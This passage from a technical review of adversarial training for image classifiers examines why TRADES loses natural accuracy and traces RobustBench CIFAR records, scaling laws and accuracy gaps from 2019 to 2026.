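| Natural accuracy | 98.93% | 84.46% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 91.23% | 48.58% |

The network is both accurate and robust on its training images, so it has enough capacity and the loss does not prevent it from meeting both goals. But little of this robustness carries over to new images. Its natural accuracy was 14.47 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with a gap of 6.19 points under ordinary training.

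They also measured how fast each network's output changes when the pixels change. The rate was 426 for an ordinary network, 26 for PGD adversarial training and 13 for TRADES at beta = 6, the smoothest of the three. But smoother networks were not always more accurate. Raising beta from 3 to 6 cut the rate from 22 to 13 and lowered natural accuracy from 85.55% to 84.46%.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and often helps it generalise. They measured natural and PGD-10 accuracy on test images.

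| Dataset and beta | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, beta = 3 | 91.85% / 54.37% | 94.10% / 62.41% |
| SVHN, beta = 6 | 91.83% / 58.12% | 93.46% / 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, beta = 3 | 85.55% / 46.63% | 86.43% / 49.01% |
| CIFAR-10, beta = 6 | 84.46% / 48.58% | 84.69% / 52.32% |

Natural and robust accuracy both rose in every row, whereas a shift along the trade-off would raise one and lower the other. On SVHN at beta = 3, dropout narrowed the gap in natural accuracy with an ordinary network from 4.0 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10 it recovered less than one of the eight points lost. Early stopping might have produced some of the same gain in robustness, since training accuracies near 99% suggest that these networks had overfitted.

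### Too few training pictures

Poor generalisation suggests a shortage of data. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues prove that such a shortage can by itself cause the conflict between robustness and accuracy. They object to earlier explanations, which predict a conflict even with unlimited data. People recognise slightly altered photographs without trouble, so an accurate and robust classifier exists. Neural networks can fit even random labels, which suggests they are flexible enough to represent it.

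Their model is linear regression without noise. The true answer for an input *x* is a weighted sum of its values, and the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly. If the true weights are (1, 0.1, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), the learner chooses (0, 0, 1), which misses the first true weight by 1 and the second by 0.1.

We now add a second input, (1, 1, 0), with correct answer 1.1, to represent a perturbed example. The smallest weights that fit both inputs are (0.55, 0.55, 1). The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second has gone from 0.1 too low to 0.45 too high. The effect on the error depends on which features vary most in the data. The expected squared error rises from 1.10 to 2.23 if the second feature has ten times the variance of the first, but falls from 1.01 to 0.41 if both have the same variance.

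A correctly labelled extra example can make the learner worse on ordinary inputs. This happens because there is too little data to determine all the weights, and the learner's bias toward small weights gives the rest poor values. Raghunathan and colleagues prove general conditions under which this occurs. Once the training inputs determine every weight, fitting more examples cannot raise the error.

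Their remedy is robust self-training, which trains an ordinary network on the labelled pictures, uses it to label many unlabelled ones, and then trains a robust network on everything. They prove that, for the linear model, the result has no higher natural error than ordinary training and the lowest possible robust error. The ordinary model's predictions on unlabelled inputs constrain the robust model where the labelled data do not.

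Two findings on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. The gap in natural error between PGD adversarial training and ordinary training shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Compared with adversarial training alone, robust self-training lowered both natural and robust error at every size of the labelled set, and most when labels were scarce. Yang and colleagues tried a version that used only labelled images, and it did not close the gap.

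Extrapolating from the shrinking gap suggests that the conflict would disappear with unlimited data. In the MNIST results of Tsipras and colleagues, however, more images made the conflict worse. Both results could be right, since MNIST is so easy that a few thousand digits are already plenty.

Robust accuracy can require more data than natural accuracy even when the classes are well separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers classes that a linear classifier can separate with a margin. For a family of such data, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, while the number needed for natural accuracy doesn't depend on it. The result is about linear classifiers, so it gives no figure for neural networks, but it shows how test results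 can be poor even when classes are as far apart as Yang and colleagues measured.

### A loss that demands the same probabilities everywhere

Other researchers blamed the loss. The lead author of the study of weight decay and batch normalisation described earlier took this view in a later paper. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, start from the worst-case loss of PGD adversarial training. Written with the true label probabilities *p_d* and the network's probabilities *p_θ*, it is

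$$R_{\text{Madry}}=\mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in B(x)}\text{KL}\big(p_d(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big).$$

The TRADES loss encourages a network to give every point in the ball the same label probabilities as the centre. A small perturbation should not change the correct label, but it may well change how certain that label is.

Take two neighbouring inputs, each in the other's ball. The first is a cat with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6. A network that reports exactly these probabilities has an average worst-case loss of 0.27. A network that answers 0.75 for both has a loss of 0.06. The true probabilities do worse than a blurred version of them, and Pang and colleagues consider this a paradox. Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares each point with its own true probabilities:

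$$R_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in B(x)}\text{KL}\big(p_d(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big).$$

The true probabilities now have zero error. In a one-dimensional test with 60,000 examples, a small network trained on the new error came close to the true probabilities, but the same network trained on the old error did not.

The example with the two cats also shows a weakness in the argument, because the blurred network still labels both inputs correctly. Blurring lowers natural accuracy only if it pushes some inputs across the decision boundary, for instance where a ball reaches towards another class. Pang and colleagues object only to the training loss. They keep the usual measure of robust accuracy because they assume that the most likely label is the same throughout the ball.

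#### From the new error to a squared distance

Nobody knows the true probabilities at perturbed photographs, so training cannot minimise the new error directly. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing the KL divergence with a true distance *D*, one that obeys the triangle inequality. For any point *x′* in the ball,

$$D\big(p_d(x'),p_\theta(x')\big)\le D\big(p_d(x'),p_d(x)\big)+D\big(p_d(x),p_\theta(x')\big).$$

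Taking the maximum over the ball and then the average gives

$$|R^D_{\text{Madry}}-C|\;\le\;R^D_{\text{SCORE}}\;\le\;R^D_{\text{Madry}}+C,$$

where *C* measures how much the true probabilities vary within a ball and does not depend on the network. Lowering the old error therefore lowers a ceiling on the new one. The left side gives a warning, however. If the old error falls below *C*, pushing it further down forces the new error up. In the one-dimensional test *C* was about 0.12, and the new error did start to rise when the old one reached that value. Pang and colleagues offer this as an explanation of robust overfitting, and they say that it is not conclusive.

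The same inequality links TRADES to PGD adversarial training. If a distance replaces KL and beta is at least 1, the TRADES loss is at least the PGD loss and at most 1 + 2·beta times it. The two losses therefore reach zero together, but they can otherwise differ widely, since the upper bound at beta = 6 is 13 times the PGD loss.

Plain distances trained poorly. On CIFAR-10, a loss equal to the straight-line distance gave at most 78.45% natural accuracy, against 83.21% for KL. Squared error worked better, and a version of the bound still holds for it. The changed TRADES loss is

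$$\|y-p(x)\|_2^2+\beta\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)}\|p(x)-p(x')\|_2^2,$$

where *y* is the list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Neither squared distance can exceed 2, whereas cross-entropy and KL have no limit, so a few pictures that the network gets badly wrong no longer dominate the weight update.

Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with each loss, using beta = 6 for TRADES:

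| Method | Loss | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| PGD adversarial training | Squared error | 82.13% | 49.41% |
| TRADES | KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |

With TRADES, the new squared-error loss raised natural accuracy by 2.03 points, many times the spread between runs, and robust accuracy by 0.30 points, which is within that spread. With PGD adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy by one point and slightly lowered natural accuracy. If blurred probabilities were the main reason for lost natural accuracy, both methods should have gained natural accuracy.

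In larger experiments, they added a million synthetic images and trained WRN-28-10 with squared error at several values of beta. Lowering beta from 6 to 3 raised natural accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 61%. At beta = 2, AutoAttack accuracy fell to 60.13%. Their best CIFAR-10 run at this size had 88.10% natural and 61.51% robust accuracy, compared with 85.97% and 60.73% for the training recipe they started from. On CIFAR-100, natural accuracy rose from 59.18% to 62.08% and robust accuracy from 30.81% to 31.40%. These comparisons changed both the loss and beta, and in the sweep, lowering beta alone produced a good part of the gain.

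Pang and colleagues accept that some conflict between accuracy and robustness remains after their change. The new error reconciles the two on average over the whole distribution, but a network trained on a limited sample may still have to give up some of one to gain the other.

### Margins wider than necessary

The margin of an input is its distance from the decision boundary. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* that adversarial training widens the margin more than necessary along certain adversarial directions. When the boundary lies much further than ε from one picture, the network misclassifies pictures of other classes that fall within the extra margin.

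Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) adds a term to the TRADES loss to limit this. If the attack moves the picture by δ, so that *x′* = *x* + δ, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x)+\beta\,\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)-\gamma\log p_{\tilde y}(x+2\delta).$$

The helper input *x* + 2δ lies in the same direction from *x* as *x* + δ, but twice as far away. Its label *ỹ* is a separately trained ordinary network's answer at *x* + δ, and γ sets the weight of the term. With ε = 8/255, the helper can differ from the original by up to 16/255 per pixel. The KL penalty trains the network to keep its answer up to ε, and the new term trains it to change its answer soon beyond that distance. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli call the added examples wrongly labelled in *Helper-Based Adversarial Training*, an earlier version of the work, because a person would usually still see the original object.

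They claim a notable gain in accuracy with no loss of robustness. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists HAT's results on CIFAR-10 without generated data. The table shows them beside the retuned TRADES networks from the comparison on equal terms. Each cell gives natural accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | TRADES | HAT |
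|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.45% / 49.06% | 84.90% / 49.08% |
| WRN-34-10 | 85.48% / 53.80% | 86.12% / 51.75% |

The small-network results support the claim well. HAT raises natural accuracy by 3.45 points and leaves robust accuracy almost unchanged. Boundary error rises from 32.39% to 35.82%, which offsets nearly all of the gain, so the network still gets about as many pictures wrong under attack. On the wide network, HAT gains 0.64 points of natural accuracy and loses 2.05 points of robust accuracy, and lowering beta in TRADES could have a similar effect. Different groups trained these networks, so differences of about a point may come from training settings.

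*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also blames unnecessary growth of the margin along adversarial directions, and proposes a training scheme that aims for moderate margins. A rival explanation for HAT's success is that it transfers knowledge from another model, and *Vanilla Feature Distillation for Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off in Adversarial Training* (2022) counts it among the methods that do this. Like the labels in robust self-training, HAT's helper labels come from an ordinary network, which has much higher natural accuracy. HAT's results fit both explanations, because its extra term narrows the margin and also passes on the ordinary network's answers.

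### Two parts of the KL gradient

The KL penalty can also lower natural accuracy directly. Zhang and colleagues' code sends the gradient of the penalty through both predictions, so each update pulls the clean and perturbed predictions towards each other. Cui, Zhu and colleagues, in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, prove that training on a KL divergence is equivalent to training on a sum of two losses, which separates the two pulls.

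Write *z* for the clean logits and *z′* for the perturbed ones, with *p* and *q* for the probabilities they produce. The two-part loss is

$$\tfrac14\sum_{j,k}p_jp_k\big[(z_j-z_k)-(z'_j-z'_k)\big]^2\;-\;\sum_i p_i\log q_i .$$

The first part is a weighted squared error, and it trains only the clean logits. The second part is a cross-entropy with the clean prediction as a soft label, and it trains only the perturbed logits.

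The picture used earlier to illustrate the loss shows the effect. It belongs to the first class, and the network's prediction was (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean version and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on the perturbed one. The gradient of the penalty on the three clean logits is (0.246, −0.225, −0.021), and the gradient of the clean cross-entropy is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Training moves against the gradient. At beta = 1 the first entries sum to −0.054, so the clean logit of the true class still goes up. At beta = 6 they sum to 1.17, so an update that could move each logit freely would lower the true class's logit, even though the network had classified the clean picture correctly. For this picture, the sum changes sign at a beta of about 1.2.

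Cui and colleagues changed the two-part loss in two ways. The first change lets the squared error adjust the perturbed logits as well as the clean ones. This matters most in knowledge distillation, where one network learns from another's fixed predictions. Those predictions take the place of the clean logits, so the original squared error has no effect. In TRADES the squared error already has an effect, and the change strengthens the gradient on the perturbed logits, from −0.3 to −0.546 on the first logit for the picture above.

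The second change bases the weights on all the pictures in a class. The original weight for each pair of classes, *p_j p_k*, depends on a single prediction. If the clean prediction is 99% certain, every weight between different classes is below 0.01, so the squared error has little effect. If the clean prediction is wrong, the weights emphasize the wrong classes. Weights based on the whole class vary less and encourage similar predictions within the class.

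Cui and colleagues tested the changed loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and reported state-of-the-art results. These results are good evidence that the loss is useful, but weaker evidence about why TRADES loses accuracy, because they also depend on the network and the training data.

### Unlikely classes and hard optimisation

Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*, found that TRADES training was unstable on ImageNet and did not converge. They point out that the 2019 tightness result covers only two classes. With 1,000 classes, a typical prediction has a few large probabilities and hundreds of tiny ones. They argue that the tiny ones dominate the KL penalty because very small probabilities for the perturbed image appear in its denominator.

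The formula supports this only in part. Each class's term is also multiplied by its clean probability, so a class with a clean probability of 0.0001 adds 0.0007 to the penalty even if the attack makes it a thousand times less likely. Hundreds of unlikely classes can add up to a meaningful penalty if they hold a large share of the probability, which is more plausible early in training. Li and colleagues later found more unstable TRADES runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which independently supports the instability itself. The THAT method compares internal features of the clean and attacked pictures instead of their class probabilities.

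The other analysis views KL as one of the Bregman divergences, which measure the gap between a curved function and its tangent line. For KL, the function is the negative entropy. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, use this to compare the two training losses. With two classes, and a perturbed prediction *q* that is worse than the clean prediction *p*,

$$\text{KL}(y\,\|\,q)\ge\text{KL}(y\,\|\,p)+\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

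The left side is the PGD adversarial training loss and the right side is the TRADES loss at beta = 1. If the true class gets probability 0.9 on the clean picture and 0.6 on the perturbed one, the losses are 0.51 and 0.33. Wu and colleagues conclude that splitting the loss makes it easier to optimise. The inequality is correct, but a lower value does not by itself make training easier, since halving any loss also lowers its value.

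One proposal splits the penalty again, inserting an image from partway through the attack between the clean image and the fully perturbed one. A second proposal rewards less confident (high-entropy) predictions. Both had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than TRADES on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The second proposal also suggests that the KL penalty in the 2019 code was a better choice than the paper's cross-entropy, which rewards confident predictions. Robustness stopped improving once beta exceeded 9, while natural accuracy kept falling, much as in the experiments on network width.

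### The task, the data or the loss

For CIFAR-10 at the usual ε, limited data is the best-supported of the three causes. TRADES networks are accurate and robust on their training images, the gap to ordinary training shrinks with more labelled data, and adding unlabelled images improved both natural and robust accuracy. The loss function plays a smaller part. On ResNet-18, at equal robustness, squared error recovered about two of the more than ten points of natural accuracy lost, and HAT recovered about three and a half. These gains probably overlap, and better generalisation from limited data could explain some of them.

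The case for an inherent conflict between natural accuracy and robustness is weakest on the standard benchmarks, where the classes are far apart. However, the evidence against such a conflict is a proof that a good classifier exists and a trend that may not continue. None of the methods here has produced a CIFAR-10 network with the natural accuracy of ordinary training and the robustness of TRADES. AW-Net, an architecture proposed in the 2023 paper on filter weights, came closest in natural accuracy, with 93.08%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.56%, four and a half points below HAT on ResNet-18.

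Later research has not settled the matter. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) attributes the lost accuracy to a basic approach shared by PGD adversarial training, TRADES and most later methods, and proposes adding dummy classes to the network. According to *HALO* (2025), every method that effectively raises robust accuracy still loses significant clean accuracy. The gains that Mahdi and colleagues reported in 2025 from an extra KL penalty also suggest that the TRADES loss has some room for improvement.

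Two results from 2026 support the view that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data distribution. Zhang, Peng and Yang proved a result about how fast the two errors can shrink, although in their setting both still go to zero with enough data. The robust networks of Mouton and colleagues lost accuracy on medical images. Ordinary networks for these images rely on features that predict the label but that an attacker can easily alter, and a robust network has to do without them. Medical classes may also be less cleanly separated than CIFAR-10 classes such as cats and trucks, so conclusions drawn from CIFAR-10 may not hold for them.

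## 2019 to 2026: CIFAR leaderboards and added data

If a shortage of training pictures explains most of the lost accuracy, more pictures should recover some of it. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 labelled training pictures, but far more unlabelled ones are available online. TRADES can use them because its KL penalty, which discourages decision boundaries that run too close to a picture, needs no label.

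In practice, researchers give the extra pictures labels anyway. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) applied robust self-training, in which an ordinary network guesses the missing labels, to 500,000 unlabelled pictures. A wrong guess should do less harm in TRADES than in PGD adversarial training. If the ordinary network mistakes a deer for a horse, PGD adversarial training only teaches the robust network to answer "horse" at the worst point in the picture's ball. In TRADES, only the clean cross-entropy term uses the wrong label. The penalty, which has six times the weight at beta = 6, trains the network to give the same answer throughout the ball, which is sensible whatever the animal is.

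Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 images in their 2020 experiments, and the lead of TRADES over PGD adversarial training stayed at about one point. The lead should have grown if the label-free penalty in TRADES made better use of the extra images. The guessed labels may have been good enough for both methods.

### RobustBench's rules

Most results with added data appear on RobustBench. Croce and colleagues admit a network to the leaderboard only if it meets three conditions:

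- Its output has, in general, a non-zero gradient with respect to the pixels.
- It gives the same output every time for the same input.
- It does not run an optimisation of its own while classifying a picture.

Defences that break these conditions often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust, and testing them properly requires an attack designed for each one. The conditions also exclude some sound methods. Randomized smoothing, which produced the certified result for TRADES, is excluded because it draws random noise at test time.

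RobustBench's organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting a team's own figure for robust accuracy. Outsiders can submit stronger attacks, and a second column gives the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has reached. A flag marks networks trained with extra data, because such data clearly raises both natural and robust accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 list of November 2020, all nine flagged networks were in the top twelve.

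The leaderboard does not flag generated images as extra data, since the generator learned from the 50,000 training images. The flag has therefore become a poor guide to how much data a network trained on. The network at the top of the current list trained on 300 million generated images and has no flag.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, counted the leaderboard entries in July 2026. Under the usual limit on how much each pixel can change (ℓ∞), there were 98 networks for CIFAR-10, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet. Another 20 CIFAR-10 networks were on a list that limits the straight-line distance (ℓ2) between the original and altered images.

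### The CIFAR-10 records

Carmon and colleagues took their photographs from the same web collection that supplied CIFAR-10. Few tasks have so many matching pictures available, so later groups generated their own. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) used both web photographs and generated pictures in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. In the same year, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, by many of the same researchers, used up to 100 million generated pictures. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used 50 million pictures from a newer diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) then changed the network's architecture in *Robust Principles*. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) hold the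 current record with *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

| Work | Added pictures | Network | Loss | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2019 | None | WRN-34-10 | TRADES, beta = 6 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon, 2019 | 500,000 web photographs | WRN-28-10 | TRADES, beta = 6 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal, 2020 | 500,000 web photographs | WRN-70-16 | TRADES | 91.10% | 65.87% |
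| Rebuffi, 2021 | Web photographs | WRN-70-16 | TRADES | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Rebuffi, 2021 | 1 million generated | WRN-106-16 | TRADES | 88.50% | 64.58% |
| Gowal, 2021 | 100 million generated | PreActResNet-18 | TRADES | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| Wang, 2023 | 50 million generated | WRN-70-16 | TRADES, beta = 5 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Peng, 2023 | 50 million generated | Modified WRN-70-16 | TRADES, beta = 5 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
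| Bartoldson, 2024 | 300 million generated | WRN-94-16 | TRADES, beta = 5 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust error fell by 20.63 points from the first row to the last. Of this, 8.76 points came from natural error (from 15.08% to 6.32%) and 11.87 from boundary error (from 31.84% to 19.97%). More data and computing power lowered both errors. The penalty weight beta cannot explain this, because raising it lowers boundary error but increases natural error.

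The 18-layer network in the sixth row shows how much data can help, although it did not set a record. With 100 million generated pictures, it reached 58.50%, while the best network without extra data in November 2020 reached 57.14% with 70 layers. The 18-layer network's entry appears in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website that reproduces part of a later, undated copy of the list. In that copy, the network of Carmon and colleagues had dropped from fifth in 2020 to 32nd.

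Images from a generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs probably help by adding variety, since the generator cannot add new information about the classes. A network that trains on each image only once or a few times has little chance to memorise it, so robust overfitting starts later or not at all.

Wang and Pang's method also set the CIFAR-100 record, with 75.22% natural and 42.66% robust accuracy, using a WRN-70-16 and 50 million generated images. The network's boundary error of 32.56% is about as large as that of the published TRADES network on CIFAR-10.

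### Scaling laws and ambiguous pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computing power could take this approach. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when a set of generated pictures matches the real ones statistically and grows as the two sets differ. To these runs they fitted the formula

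$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where *L* is the loss on attacked test pictures, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training pictures. *A*, *B*, *E*, *a* and *b* are constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but nothing in the formula shrinks *E* except better pictures. *B* and *E* both grow with the FID.

Adversarial training takes about 7,822 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger network means fewer pictures. According to the fit, the network and the number of good pictures should grow at nearly the same rate as the budget increases. If the pictures are poor, most of any extra budget should go to the network, because each additional picture improves it less.

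By this measure, Wang and Pang's record network was too large. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for Wang and Pang's network. With more compute, they trained a network that set the record of 73.71%. They trained both networks on a mix of one real image for every seven generated ones. A network trained on generated images alone still reached 71.7%.

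The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and perfect images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record network. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude deserves little trust by itself, and two versions of the formula give different estimates of how much improving the images would help. In one, the floor *E* falls from 0.56 to 0.48 as the FID goes from 1.76 to zero, and in the other it falls only from 0.55 to 0.52.

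To check whether such a ceiling is plausible, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled the record network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people also classified the originals. The people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

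The team judged 727 of the 2,629 attacked pictures invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The others showed nothing clear. Excluding all 727 raises the record network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

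Three team members are a small and not very independent sample. The attack targeted the network, not the people, so the 90.46% does not measure how robust human vision is. AutoAttack might produce more or fewer invalid pictures against a different or stronger network. Still, even a few such pictures contradict the assumption that a picture's true label stays the same throughout its epsilon-ball.

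This also limits what Yang and colleagues showed by measuring distances between classes. No photograph of a deer in CIFAR-10 is close to one of a horse, but a picture that people would take for a horse can still lie inside a deer's ball. By the team's count, this happened with about 3% of the test pictures. These cases resemble the alternating-interval example, in which no classifier can be right about every point. Bartoldson and colleagues found in early tests that training attacks can also create invalid pictures. The KL penalty then pushes the network to keep calling a picture a deer after it has stopped looking like one.

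### How many leading networks use TRADES

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list of 2 April 2026, the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first and their WRN-82-8 ranks third. They trained both with TRADES at beta = 5. MeanSparse, which adds a component to the record network after training, ranks second. On the CIFAR-100 list of 3 April 2026, Wang and Pang's network ranks first, and the same network with MeanSparse ranks second. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and needs no further training, ranks third.

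| | CIFAR-10, first three places | CIFAR-100, first three places |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, nothing added | 2 | 1 |
| Component added after training to a TRADES network | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture of a robust and an ordinary classifier | 0 | 1 |
| PGD adversarial training | 0 | 0 |

In November 2020, at least six of the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 networks were trained with TRADES or a close variant of it. Four came from Gowal and colleagues, one from Wu and colleagues and one from Carmon and colleagues. The network that Rice and colleagues trained with PGD adversarial training and early stopping ranked 17th, two places above the published TRADES network.

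TRADES is therefore the usual loss among the leading entries, but these entries are not independent evidence for it. Bartoldson and colleagues say they followed the settings of Wang and Pang, including the loss and its beta. Peng and Xu took the same approach and changed the network. Anyone trying to set a record starts from the previous one, so a choice made for a gain of about a point can survive for years without anyone testing it again.

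MeanSparse illustrates the leaderboard's column for the best known attack. It adds a component that removes small variations of a network's internal signals around their average. These variations matter little for ordinary pictures but carry much of an attack's effect. Under AutoAttack, the component raised the record network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaces the component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, the method that broke thermometer encoding in 2018, lowered this to 73.10%, erasing the gain. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack reduced robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below that of the network without the component.

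The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any known attack is therefore still 73.71%. Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest network on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the record had stood for about two years.

### What the loss contributed

Some pairs of published results differ mainly in one choice, so we can roughly compare the effect of the loss with the effects of other choices. Every network here was trained with TRADES, except in the comparisons of the two losses.

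| Change | Networks | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training to TRADES | WRN-28-10, no added pictures | 1.11 points |
| PGD adversarial training to TRADES | WRN-28-10, 500,000 added pictures | 1.04 points |
| 500,000 added pictures | WRN-70-16 | 8.73 points |
| Larger network | WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, 500,000 added pictures | 3.11 points |
| Better training recipe, 2019 to 2020 | WRN-28-10, 500,000 added pictures | 3.23 points |
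| Smaller network and more pictures at equal cost | WRN-70-16 to WRN-82-8 | 0.90 points |
| More computing power | WRN-82-8 to WRN-94-16 | 2.12 points |
| Modified architecture | WRN-70-16, 50 million added pictures | 0.38 points |

Added images raised robust accuracy roughly eight times as much as the change of loss did. In the same pair of WRN-70-16 networks, they also raised natural accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%, while switching from PGD adversarial training to TRADES usually lowers it by a point or two. The gains do not simply add up, because a larger network benefits more from extra data. The pairs also do not perfectly isolate each change. The change of recipe, for example, combines weight averaging, a smoother activation function and other settings.

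The effect of longer training is hard to separate from the effect of added data. In the scaling experiments, each run used nearly every generated image only once, so a run on 100 million images lasted as long as 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10. The added images make such a long run useful, because without them it would mostly produce robust overfitting.

Bartoldson and colleagues varied the network, the number of pictures and their quality over hundreds of runs, but they used the TRADES loss in all of them. The loss in their formula is also the TRADES loss, at beta = 5. Their results therefore cannot show whether PGD adversarial training would do as well with 300 million pictures. The comparison at 500,000 pictures suggests a difference of about one point, but that may not hold with 600 times as many.

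### The accuracy that robust networks give up

Papers on robust training usually compare a new network with earlier robust networks, so readers rarely learn how accurate an ordinary network would be. Bunzel calculated the difference for all 186 networks on RobustBench. These are the averages for the two CIFAR lists with a limit on each pixel:

| Natural accuracy compared with | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
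|---|---|---|
| The best ordinary network | −12.01 points | −29.47 points |
| An ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture | −7.59 points | −17.47 points |
| The best ordinary network, ten most robust networks only | −5.85 points | −21.21 points |

The best ordinary network has a natural accuracy of 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 96.08% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the published TRADES network was 14.58 points below the best ordinary network, and the 2024 record network is 5.82 points below it. The gap has shrunk by more than half while robust accuracy rose by twenty points, which is consistent with the view that the loss of natural accuracy comes largely from a shortage of data. The gap is still large even for the leading networks on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many pictures of each.

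Someone choosing a product cares about the best ordinary network, but measuring how much accuracy robust training loses requires comparing networks of the same architecture. Bunzel found a published ordinary accuracy for exactly the same architecture for only 90 of the 186 robust networks. For most of the others, he used a related architecture, such as a WRN-40-8 with 95.34% accuracy in place of the WRN-70-16. With exact matches only, the average gap is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100.

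Even the matched comparison probably understates how much natural accuracy the newest robust networks lose. The ordinary networks trained on 50,000 images, while the robust ones had up to 300 million more generated images. Those extra images might have made the ordinary networks more accurate too. Bunzel also names MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 network, at 75.28%, which overlooks the later attack, but this has little effect on the averages for natural accuracy.

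MixedNUTS has the smallest gap on the CIFAR-10 list, 4.27 points. Part of its accuracy comes from an ordinary classifier, so the small gap is due more to this second network than to better robust training.

### TRADES as a habit

Outside the leaderboards, researchers use TRADES both as a tool and as a baseline to beat. *TASER* (2026) proposes a method for making networks smoother and tests it on top of ordinary training, PGD adversarial training, TRADES at beta = 6 and MART, a loss that gives more weight to misclassified pictures. It also combines TRADES and MART with adversarial weight perturbation. *SORA* sets beta to 6, citing the recommendation of Zhang and colleagues. Mouton and colleagues used TRADES as a tool, without proposing a new defence.

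An AI system has picked up the habit as well. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, set AI agents 140 research tasks, each of which asks for a better version of one component of a machine-learning system. One task was to improve adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The agent based on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote a loss that it named "Robust Focal TRADES":

$$-\log p_y(x)+w\big[-\log p_y(x')+6\,\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\big],\qquad w=1-p_y(x').$$

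The loss adds the cross-entropy on the perturbed picture to TRADES and gives both attack terms more weight when the network is less sure of the true class under attack. For the three-class picture in the earlier TRADES example, *w* is 0.6 and the total is 1.66, close to the 1.61 of plain TRADES. A comment in the agent's code lists the two predictions in the KL term in the wrong order, a mistake that also recurs in papers by people.

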